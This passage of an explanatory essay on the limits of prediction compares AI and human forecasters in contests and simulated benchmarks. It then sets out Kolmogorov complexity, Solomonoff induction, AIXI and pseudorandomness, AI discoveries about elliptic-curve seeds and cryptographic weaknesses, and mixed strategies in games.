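| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four rounds, but not in 2026. If the two teams had been equally good in the summer, luck would have produced a gap at least as large as the actual one about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The best people were still slightly ahead of the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Only the best bots have caught up, since a team of all 274 bots scored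 −12.08.

An AI system won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. No AI had won the Cup before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Robert de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) had already reported in August that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville has been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people. The Cup is weaker evidence than the team contests, because the winner of a large competition has probably been lucky as well as skilful.

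The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate test called ForecastBench. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some of the questions come from datasets such as share prices and conflict records, and others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. However, the Institute had last polled superforecasters in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to poll superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

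Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disputes the finding in *Not So Fast*. It argues that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with just a database. It also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, since the Institute itself had found a correlation of 0.994 between such prices and the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5. The company has a commercial interest, but the second objection is serious. A system that repeats the market price will be as accurate as the traders without knowing anything they don't. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and still found the teams level, so copying other forecasters in the contest can't explain that result.

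### What the next results would have to show

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because no team contest has shown AI clearly ahead of trained people. But it was hardly tested in the first half of 2025, when the bots were 18 to 20 points behind. Parity would not confirm it either, because a system on its way to a large lead would also have to reach parity first.

If the ceiling is close to human level, the bot team's score should stay near zero even as developers switch to much more capable models and let them read more sources. If AI is still improving, the score should rise above zero and stay there. The bots gained about two points a month between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. At that pace they would have been about seven points ahead in the summer, but they were roughly level. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because the summer score has a margin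 of error of around six points and the earlier scores are uncertain too.

Small leads will be hard to detect. With 99 questions, the spring contest had a margin of error of ±3.6 points, and reducing it to ±2 points would take about 325 questions. A two-point lead amounts to only 0.03 bits per question, so Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call it meaningless. The professionals' 20-point lead in 2025 would be hard to dismiss that way.

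Another test would be to average the two teams' forecasts. For any question, the squared error of the average is:

average of the two squared errors − (difference between the forecasts)² / 4

If two equally accurate teams typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging their forecasts improves the score by 0.01. Neither team has therefore reached the best accuracy possible for someone who sees both forecasts. Close agreement would be less informative, since the teams might be making the same mistakes.

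A score that stayed near zero for years wouldn't prove that chance was the cause, either. Bots learn from human writing and use the same news as people, so they may share human blind spots. If the professionals start to rely on AI, both groups could also improve while the gap between them stayed the same. Before blaming chance, we would need evidence that new kinds of information and better methods no longer improved anyone's forecasts.

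### Replaying a strategy game to find the true odds

In a simulated world, researchers can measure the irreducible error directly. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, do this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization in which rival civilizations build cities, trade and fight wars. Their method has four steps:

1. Let five computer-controlled civilizations play until turn 60, and save the game.
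2. Play on from the saved game to turn 210 a thousand times, changing only the random numbers that the program uses.
3. Count how often an event happens, such as one civilization capturing another's city. This share is q.
4. Give an AI model a written report of the game up to turn 60, ask for the probability of the event, and compare the answer with q.

The program is deterministic given its seed, the starting number from which it generates all its random numbers. A mind that knew the seed could therefore predict every replay exactly. The irreducible error in this experiment is the error that remains for someone who knows everything in the saved game except the seed.

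Lee and colleagues tested 24 models on eight games. For the main set of 750 questions, they chose events whose true probabilities were spread fairly evenly between 5% and 95%, which makes the irreducible error roughly 0.18 per question. The average model had a further, reducible error of 0.141. The best model's was 0.103, more than a third of its total error. Predicting each event from how often similar events happened in the other games gave a reducible error of only 0.074. Every model also did worse than someone who always said 50%, although the even spread of probabilities made that an unusually good answer.

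Part of the reducible error comes from missing information rather than poor reasoning, because the written report had no map and left out much of what was in the saved game. The models also had no access to the other games. Lee and colleagues ran them at their lowest reasoning settings. When seven models were given more time to reason about 200 of the questions, five improved, but all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

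A simulated epidemic helps show whether poor forecasts come from bad reasoning or missing information. The models received a report on the first 20 days of an outbreak among 5,000 people and had to forecast the number of new infections. The report contained all the information needed to use the standard equations for the spread of disease. A forecast from those equations beat 17 of the 24 models, so those 17 could have made better forecasts from the same information.

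The games can't show how close people are to the ceiling, because no people answered the questions. A strategy game is also simpler than world politics. But if professional forecasters and AI systems received the same reports, the method could show how far each group was from the true odds in a simulated world, and how the two groups compared.

### Why conditional forecasts go wrong

Governments often want to know what will happen if they adopt a policy, which requires a conditional forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that the systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but that they expected gradual improvement as the systems became more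 capable.

A conditional forecast isn't necessarily a forecast of cause and effect. Suppose the economy is more likely to be weak in the years after an opposition party wins. The party may have caused the weakness, or voters may have chosen it because the economy was already weak. Researchers can observe only one outcome of each real election, but they can rerun a simulation from the same point with one thing changed and compare the results.

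Lee and colleagues used the Freeciv replays to test simple conditional forecasts. After a model gave a probability for an event, they revealed one fact about the next 30 turns, for example that a civilization lost three cities. They compared the model's new forecast with how often the event occurred in the replays where the fact was true. When the fact clearly mattered, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the changes were often too large or too small, so learning the fact did not improve the models' accuracy on average.

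After the fact was revealed, the models had an average reducible error of 0.119. Ignoring the fact and using the rate from other games would have given an error of 0.064. These figures exclude irreducible error, so chance can't explain the failure. Some of the error again comes from what the report left out, but the models were also poor at judging how much a piece of news should change a forecast.

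Sudden changes of trend cause similar trouble. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models the early part of simulated epidemics that grew rapidly and then declined after a public-health intervention. More capable models made worse forecasts because they detected the rapid growth and extended it too confidently. When the growth was slow and steady before a similar drop, more capable models did better. When forecasting Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, one model mentioned that a currency reform might stop it but gave this possibility far too little weight. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

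This may not be a general weakness of capable models. In the later Freeciv experiments, more capable models made better forecasts of quantities such as population and territory at every time horizon. Either way, if an error depends on which model makes the forecast, at least part of it can be reduced.

### Errors about the progress of AI

According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have also underestimated the progress of AI itself every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, before the end of the year. AI solved one within months, with the proof about fluid flow mentioned earlier. Log loss penalizes a 5% forecast by 4.3 bits when the event happens, compared with 1 bit for a 50% forecast.

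One such surprise proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But if chance were the whole explanation, forecasters should have overestimated progress about as often as they underestimated it. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bad model, since forecasters could have reduced them by raising all their estimates. Still, one unusually fast year can make dozens of forecasts wrong together, so these forecasts amount to only a few independent tests. Some experts who spoke to Alexander didn't think there was a special problem.

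The errors also go in both directions. In January, a writer for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted the length of software tasks that AI could complete by the end of the year, and by early March found the predictions clearly too low. The writer's predictions for 2025, also scored in the newsletter, were somewhat too high for AI's test scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

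Missing information probably explains part of the problem. AI companies can test new models for months before outsiders learn what they can do, so an employee might have given much better odds on the Millennium Problem. Neither secrecy nor a habit of guessing too low is a limit set by chance. Trained forecasters do not seem to have been close to the ceiling on this subject, though this doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction was about geopolitical events.

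### Markets and the profits of AI traders

Financial markets give forecasters a reason to correct one another's errors. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a law passes costs 60 cents, and an AI correctly judges the chance to be 65%. The AI will gain 5 cents per contract on average, so it should keep buying until the price reaches about 65 cents. The price then reflects what the AI knew, and only new information will move it. If traders could tell which way the next news would push the price, they would already have bought or sold. Share prices work similarly, although investors also expect a return for waiting and taking risks.

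When traders predict well, changes in a market's price can become unpredictable even if the event itself is far from random. A contract at 99 cents may be almost impossible to trade profitably, though its outcome is nearly certain. Failure to beat a market is therefore evidence that the other traders are good, but little evidence of how much irreducible error remains.

Some mispricing should survive because finding it costs money. Alexander tried a system from the company FutureSearch that took five minutes and $8 of credits to forecast whether colds would become half as common by 2040. A trader who expects to gain 5 cents per contract would have to buy 160 contracts to recover that $8, spending $96 at 60 cents each. In a very small market, those purchases might raise the price enough to remove the expected gain. As AI forecasts get cheaper, traders can afford to correct smaller errors.

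The known claims of large profits from AI forecasting come mostly from people with something to sell. At a conference in June 2026, the founder of an AI forecasting startup told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with investments designed not to depend on the market's overall direction. Alexander believed them, but such stories help startups attract customers and investors. FutureSearch, which claims to be beating the stock market, had also offered Alexander the use of its system for the article.

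The first claim would be remarkable if true. In a market with accurate prices, no strategy can give a trader more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. If Alexander had chosen the trader in advance, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. However, if hundreds of thousands of people trade, a few could get this lucky, and they would be the most likely to talk about it at conferences. A complete record of every account the company had used, including those that lost money, would be much better evidence.

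Even a real profit might come from reacting to news a few seconds before other traders, which takes speed more than foresight. If the profits came from better forecasts made well before the news, they would show that market prices contained some reducible error that people had missed. Such profits would also be hard to repeat on a larger scale, because the badly priced markets where $35 can grow quickly are far too small for $2 million.

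## Whether a mind can tell randomness from an undiscovered pattern

The price movements that traders cannot predict may be random, or they may follow a pattern that nobody has found. The same is true of the errors left in a weather forecast or a study of people's lives. Mathematicians have worked out what it would mean for no pattern to be left, and how far any mind could go towards confirming that.

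### Why almost every string has no pattern

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits, written K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If a string has a pattern, a program can store the pattern instead of the whole string. Three people introduced the idea independently in the 1960s, according to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025). Ray Solomonoff wanted to understand how to learn from experience, Andrei Kolmogorov wanted to measure information, and Gregory Chaitin wanted to define randomness.

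Entropy describes a process that could have had several outcomes, whereas complexity belongs to a single string. A fair coin is exactly as likely to land heads a million times in a row as to produce any other particular sequence, but the two records differ greatly in complexity:

| String of one million bits | Shortest program | How it looks to someone who doesn't know its source |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Very short | Obviously patterned |
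| The binary digits of pi | Short, since it needs only a formula for pi | Random |
| Output of a pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed | The generator's program plus 256 bits | Random |
| Record of a million fair coin tosses | Almost certainly about a million bits | Random |

A counting argument shows that nearly all strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Programs are also strings of bits, so fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ of them are shorter than n − c bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 2ᶜ of the n-bit strings has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20.

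The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, because a program can begin with an interpreter for another language. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that an infinite sequence is almost impossible to shorten exactly when a gambler cannot profit from any regularity in it. This matches the idea of a market with nothing left to predict.

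### Why nobody can prove that no pattern remains

To prove that a string has a pattern, someone only has to write a short program that outputs it and run the program. Proving that no pattern exists is much harder. The obvious method is to run every shorter program and check that none outputs the string. But some programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify them all, so a program that has been running for a year might still output the string later.

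Chaitin proved in the 1970s that no cleverer method can get round this. Bédard introduces the proof with a puzzle about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". That phrase has only 19 syllables, so it seems to describe a number that it says nobody can describe so briefly. Chaitin's argument replaces the phrase with a program:

1. Choose a consistent formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof that never leads to a contradiction, and a number L.
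2. List every possible proof in the system, starting with the shortest.
3. Stop at the first proof that some particular string has a complexity greater than L.
4. Print that string.

The program has to contain the axioms, the rules and the number L. Suppose the axioms and rules take 2,000 bits and L is 3,000, which takes another 12 bits to write down. If the program ever stopped, its 2,012 bits would print a string that the system had proved needs more than 3,000. The system could confirm this by following the program step by step, and would then contradict itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove that any string needs more than 3,000 bits, even though nearly every million-bit string has a complexity close to a million bits.

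Finzi and colleagues report that the limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. A mind could raise it by adopting more axioms, but these also make the program longer, so the limit rises only by about the length of the added axioms.

The theorem doesn't prevent a mind from being almost certain that a string is random. If somebody tosses a fair coin a million times, the chance that any program can shorten the record by more than 100 bits is less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But this confidence comes from knowing about the coin, and studying the record alone can't replace that knowledge. The certified random numbers described earlier also depend on physical evidence about where they came from. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what produces share prices. Failing to find a pattern in them may be good evidence that the obvious patterns are absent, but it can't rule out others.

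A similar limit may apply to a mind's knowledge of its own abilities. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that no agent can calculate, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead it can predict. The paper only sketches a proof, and the claim is about all environments at once, so the simple formula given earlier still gives a useful estimate for a particular system with a known Lyapunov exponent.

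### A predictor that considers every pattern

Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that would find any pattern a program can express. It considers every program that could be producing the observations and gives each a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A program that is 10 bits longer than another therefore has about a thousandth of its weight. After each observation, the method drops the programs that predicted wrongly, or reduces the weight of those that gave the observation a low probability. It then predicts the next bit from the weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

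After seeing 010101, for example, the method gives some weight to a program that prints those digits and then only zeros. But that program has to store when to switch, so a program that repeats "01" will probably be shorter and get more weight. Benthall's predictor had no intelligent way to choose its starting beliefs without evidence, and Solomonoff's answer to that problem was to prefer short programs.

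Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a limit on the method's errors. Suppose the true process gives the next bit a probability p of being 1, while the method gives it m. If K is the complexity of the true process, then over the whole sequence:

expected total of (m − p)² ≤ K × ln 2 / 2

For K = 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347, however long the sequence is. Over a million observations, the average squared error is therefore at most 0.00035, a typical gap of 1.9 percentage points between the method's probability and the true one. Over a billion observations, the gap is at most 0.06 points.

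The limit follows from how the method assigns weights. The true process is one of the candidates and starts with a weight of at least 2⁻ᴷ. On any sequence, the method's total log loss is therefore at most K bits more than that of a predictor who knew the true process. A gap of d between two probabilities adds at least 2d²/ln 2 bits to the loss on average, and dividing K by 2/ln 2 gives the limit above. Because the total reducible error is finite, almost all the error that remains in the long run comes from the process's own randomness.

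If the process is deterministic, the method eventually stops making wrong guesses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit of about 1.4 wrong guesses per bit of the program that generates the sequence. The limit falls to one per bit if the method always guesses the likelier bit. Each wrong guess then means that the method gave the true bit a probability of 50% or less, which adds at least one bit to the log loss. The total log loss can't exceed the program's length, so a 1,000-bit program can cause at most 1,000 wrong guesses.

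With a random process, the method never stops making wrong guesses, but its error rate approaches that of someone who knows the process. Suppose K is 1,000 and the best possible guesser is wrong 30% of the time. A formula in the same work implies that the method would be wrong at most 4.2 percentage points more often than that guesser over a million guesses, and at most 0.13 points more often over a billion.

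These guarantees require long records. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the result as a justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. Nobody knows the complexity of a process such as a national economy. If it were a trillion bits, the limit on the total squared error would be about 347 billion, too large to help someone with only a million observations. The limit also doesn't determine when the errors will occur, and one might affect an important decision.

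A mind also can't carry out the method exactly; it can only approximate it. To calculate the exact weights, it would have to know what every program eventually outputs, including programs that may never output another bit.

### An upper bound on machine intelligence

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, uses Solomonoff's method to choose actions as well as to predict. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. It explores when it expects the knowledge to be useful later, and stops once it knows enough.

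Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence:

Legg-Hutter score = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × V

The sum runs over all computable tasks. K is the complexity of a task and V is the agent's expected total reward in it. By definition, no agent can score higher than AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues call AIXI the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence.

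Randomness limits AIXI too. If a task paid a dollar for each correct guess of a fair coin toss, AIXI would average 50 cents per toss, as any other agent would. AIXI can also do worse than another agent at a particular task because it has to learn what the task is, while a program designed for chess, for example, has the rules built in.

Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, describe several weaknesses of the theory. Neither AIXI nor the score can be computed. Programs can approximate AIXI, but simple versions need rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence. AIXI is also outside the set of environments it considers, so it can't think of itself as part of the world or reason about another AIXI. Laplace's intelligence had a similar problem because it could predict the world only from outside it. In 2025, researchers extended the theory to agents that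 reason about worlds containing others like themselves.

A more practical problem is that the weights depend on the choice of programming language. Changing the language can add or remove an interpreter, and an interpreter of only 100 bits can change a task's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. This arbitrary choice could therefore reverse the ranking of two real agents. An average over all computable worlds may also have little to do with usefulness in ours. AIXI is good evidence that intelligence has a ceiling, but these problems prevent the score from reliably measuring how far below it people are.

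### Why powerful predictors have to be complex

A simple program that came close to Solomonoff's method would be extremely useful. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proved that no such program can learn every sequence, or even every fairly simple one. For any predictor, one can write a second program that computes the predictor's next guess and outputs the opposite bit. The predictor will always be wrong, like someone who tells Ismael's lamp what it is about to do. Guessing at random would make the predictor right only about half the time.

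The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor it defeats. A simple predictor therefore fails on at least one simple sequence, and a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity of roughly n or more. Legg also proved that some predictors only slightly more complex than this minimum can learn all of these sequences.

A mind can still learn to predict sequences more complex than itself. A simple program can learn any repeating sequence, even if the repeated part is a million random bits. Only sequences that are extraordinarily slow to generate require a complex predictor. Legg describes one simple predictor that eventually learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can produce within 2ⁿ steps. After n observations, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps.

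Although few physical processes are likely to be too slow for this predictor, it takes far too long to run. After just 100 observations, its next guess could require about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, or around 10³⁵ years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second. Real minds need a great deal of built-in or learned knowledge largely because such a search would take them too long.

Legg also used Chaitin's argument to show that we can't identify the most powerful predictors by mathematical proof. Beyond a complexity of about 1,000 bits, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular program can learn all sequences of that complexity. Such programs exist, and engineers might build one, but they would have to judge it by its results.

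### What looks random to a mind with limited computing

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a widely used software library that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. A generator is secure if no test with a feasible running time can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no feasible predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. Programs that need random numbers can therefore nearly always use pseudorandom ones, and in some cases mathematicians can remove the random choices entirely.

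Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. A mind with unlimited computing faces only 256 bits of entropy, because after a few hundred bits of output it could try every seed, find the right one and predict the rest. Finzi and colleagues prove that a feasible predictor would have a log loss of almost the full million bits. Nearly all of this loss is reducible in principle, but not with any realistic amount of computing.

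They therefore define information relative to the observer's computing power. For a given time limit, they look for the program that minimises:

length of the program + expected log loss of its predictions

Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer can learn from data. The rest of the information in the data still looks random to that observer. Coin tosses and pseudorandom output both have almost no epiplexity, while ordinary text and working computer code have a lot.

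Structure in this sense can come from computation alone. The program AlphaZero started with only the rules of each board game, which take up very little space, and learned to play far better than people by playing against itself. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells change according to a few simple rules, groups of cells form objects that move and collide in regular ways. A mind with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell and ignore the objects, but a limited mind can save a lot of work by learning how the objects behave. The limited mind may therefore have more to learn than the rules contain.

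Pseudorandom generators require one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers believe one-way functions exist but haven't proved it, and such beliefs can turn out to be wrong. Genewein and colleagues mention that in 2026 AI systems produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that certain logic problems take exponentially long to solve.

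### The seeds of the American elliptic curves

Another 2026 discovery concerned numbers that had looked random for 26 years. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use for digital signatures and encryption. A 160-bit number called a seed determined part of each curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from.

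Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found curves with a secret weakness. Cook's *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026) points out that the suspicion was reasonable, because the NSA did put a backdoor in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best earlier explanation, that NSA employee Jerry Solinas had produced the seeds from a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

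Anthropic's AI model Claude found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator. Somebody had started it with the current time in seconds, taken 20 bytes of output at a time, and tested whether each group gave a valid curve. Valsorda (2026) confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing a new program that reproduced the seeds. For example, the seed of the popular curve P-256 is the 1,842nd group generated when drand48 is started with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

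The match can't be a coincidence. Trying every second of 1997 and 1998, and the first 10,000 groups after each, would produce about 6 × 10¹¹ candidates. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, so the chance of finding a particular one by luck would be about 4 × 10⁻³⁷. The number of candidates is also small enough that ordinary computers could have searched them all years earlier. People already had all the data they needed and lacked only the right guess about the method, so this part of their uncertainty was reducible.

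Only 10 of the 21 valid seeds that Valsorda lists belong to published curves, including NIST's five, and nobody has found a rule that explains which seeds were chosen. Valsorda suggests that a bug may have rejected good seeds about half the time. The 21 yes-or-no choices can be listed in 21 bits, so a rule that took more than 21 bits to state would be no better than the list itself. There may be too little data to tell a hidden rule from a bug.

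Claude's discovery shows that the NSA had very little freedom to choose the curves. Even if the agency could pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves, it had only about 30 bits of choice. That was enough to find a curve with a one-in-a-billion weakness, but not the much rarer kind that some critics had described, which would have required about 70 bits. The discovery doesn't prove that the curves are secure, but most specialists already trusted them, and Anthropic told readers that they didn't need to do anything differently. It also doesn't show that AI can break secure pseudorandom generators, because drand48 wasn't designed to resist attack and was seeded only with the time.

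### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", and that they do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. They now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

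AI had already found weaknesses in less widely used cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an improved attack on a shortened version of the common cipher AES and an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer signature scheme. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The December announcement is strong evidence that experts can overlook an important pattern for a long time, even when they have good reasons to look for it. The public doesn't know how much easier the weaknesses make an attack, and even a method far better than earlier ones can take too long to be practical. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, also reads the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

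The weaknesses in the announcement don't show that a better mind could eventually break every pseudorandom generator, and the companies themselves are relying on other cryptography to replace the weakened kind. The announcement is also weak evidence about hidden patterns in markets or the weather. Each cipher certainly had a pattern to find because someone designed it with a short rule and a short key, whereas a share price may depend on millions of separate events that no short program could reproduce. Some messages would stay secret even from a mind with unlimited computing, such as those encrypted with a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and never reused.

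## Random choice as a defence and as a tool

Random choices can protect the weaker side in many contests besides codebreaking. Suppose you play rock-paper-scissors by secretly rolling a die, so that each move has a one-third chance. Whatever your opponent plays, you are equally likely to win, draw or lose. A superintelligence would therefore win a third of the rounds on average, the same as a small child. The drawback is that you would also win only a third of the rounds, on average, against someone who always plays rock.

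### What a mixed strategy guarantees

A player who gives each option a probability and then chooses at random is using a mixed strategy. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers any two-player game with finitely many options in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

max over p of min over q of E(p, q) = min over q of max over p of E(p, q) = v

Here E(p, q) is the first player's average winnings when the players use the mixed strategies p and q. The first player can choose a p that wins at least v on average whatever the second player does, and the second player can choose a q that limits the first player's average winnings to at most v. These guarantees hold even if the opponent knows the probabilities and has unlimited computing power, as long as the opponent doesn't know the outcome of the random choice in advance.

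Random choice sometimes works best with unequal probabilities. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) describes a game in which you and an opponent each pick heads or tails, and you win if the picks match. You win or lose $1.50 if you picked heads and $1 if you picked tails. Let p be your probability of picking heads. Your average winnings are 2.5p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2.5p against tails. Both are zero when p is 40%, so your opponent can't expect to profit from either choice. If you picked heads half the time, an opponent who noticed could always pick tails and win an average of 25 cents per round.

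The guarantee may offer little protection if the game is unfair. Suppose a guard can watch one of ten doors and a thief tries one. If the guard chooses at random, any thief, superintelligent or foolish, will succeed 90% of the time. Random moves are no defence in chess, where each player sees the whole board and can reply to a move after it has been made.

### Secrecy against any codebreaker

Claude Shannon proved a similar guarantee for secret messages in a classified 1945 report, published in revised form in 1949. To use a one-time pad, the sender tosses a fair coin for each bit of the message and flips the bit if the coin lands heads. The receiver has a copy of the tosses and uses it to flip the same bits back.

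Suppose an eavesdropper thinks there is an 80% chance that a one-bit message is 1. The transmitted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message was, so the eavesdropper still puts the chance at 80% after reading it. For a longer message, each possible text of the same length has exactly one key that would encrypt it to the intercepted text, and all keys are equally likely. More intelligence can't help, because the intercepted text contains no information about the message except its length.

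The key must be random, secret, at least as long as the message and never reused. Shannon also proved that no cipher can give this protection with fewer possible keys than possible messages. If the sender uses the same key for two messages, the transmitted texts differ exactly where the original messages differ, and an eavesdropper who compares them can often work out both. The cipher also gives no protection against a thief who copies the key.

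### Why people randomise badly

People find it hard to be unpredictable without a die or a coin. In 1953 Shannon described a machine that guesses whether a person will move a lever left or right. According to Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), it looks for patterns in the person's earlier moves, yet is very difficult to beat.

Scott Aaronson later wrote a similar program for students, who tried to type the letters "f" and "d" unpredictably. As Aaronson explains in *aaronson-oracle*, the notes to an online version, the program looked at the last five letters and predicted the letter that had most often followed them before. There are only 32 such sequences, but the program typically guessed right at least 70% of the time. At that rate, an opponent who bet a dollar on each guess would gain 40 cents per letter on average. One student, who said he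 "just used his free will", held the program to 50%.

People trying to be random typically switch too often and avoid long runs, as Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026) note in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*. In ten fair coin tosses, a run of at least four heads or four tails occurs almost half the time. Kim and colleagues recorded nine people playing 108 rock-paper-scissors matches of 300 rounds each. Against each other, a few players produced more complex sequences than anyone had against a computer that chose at random. Perhaps players have to drop a habit when a human opponent exploits it, but nine people are too few to establish this.

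Even a slight habit can help an opponent. *What writing a failed rock paper scissors program taught me* (2025) considers someone who plays rock 36% of the time. If the other two moves are equally common, an opponent who always plays paper wins 36% of rounds and loses 32%, and the advantage adds up over many rounds. A learning program can discover such a habit without being told about it, but it can't exploit a player who randomises properly.

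Computers can fail in a different way, because their random numbers usually come from a deterministic rule. In an early rock-paper-scissors contest for programs, one entry cheated by working out the state of the random number generator and playing the move that would beat the generator's next one. A secure pseudorandom generator would prevent this. *Repeated Matching Pennies* (2011) proves that two players with limited computing power can play close to the ideal strategy with far fewer coin tosses than rounds if and only if one-way functions exist. Against an opponent with unlimited computing power, they would need fresh random bits throughout the game.

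### Skill in games of chance and hidden information

Finding the right probabilities in a complicated game takes great skill. Poker combines chance with hidden cards, but in 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player Texas hold'em. The match lasted 120,000 hands, enough for a modest advantage to outweigh luck. By 2019 another program had beaten professionals at tables with several players.

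A Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards. In Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces, each player can arrange their 40 pieces in more than 10³³ ways. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe Ataraxos, an AI that learned Stratego by playing against itself. Before each move, it generates likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out its options under each guess, and becomes more likely to choose the moves that did best.

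Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. If the two had been equally good and the games independent, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been about 1 in 3,900. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, while Ataraxos didn't adapt to Niemeijer's play.

According to Sokota and colleagues, playing Stratego well requires a lot of randomising, so good players beat top players more often than they would in chess. Even so, the best human didn't come close to the AI. A perfect mixed strategy would protect a Stratego player from any opponent, but nobody knows one, and a player who arranged and moved the pieces completely at random would soon lose.

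The same is true of Generals.io, a fast online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an AI that beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The second result alone is less conclusive, since an equally good player would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time. But the AI also finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public server.

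### How well language models randomise

These game programs learn to mix their moves, but general-purpose language models do it badly without help. When Yang and Zhang asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with 45% probability and "0" otherwise, it answered "1" in 2 of 100 separate attempts. All eight models they tested nearly always gave whichever answer was supposed to be slightly more likely. In the game with the $1.50 prize, models could work out the correct probabilities but didn't follow them.

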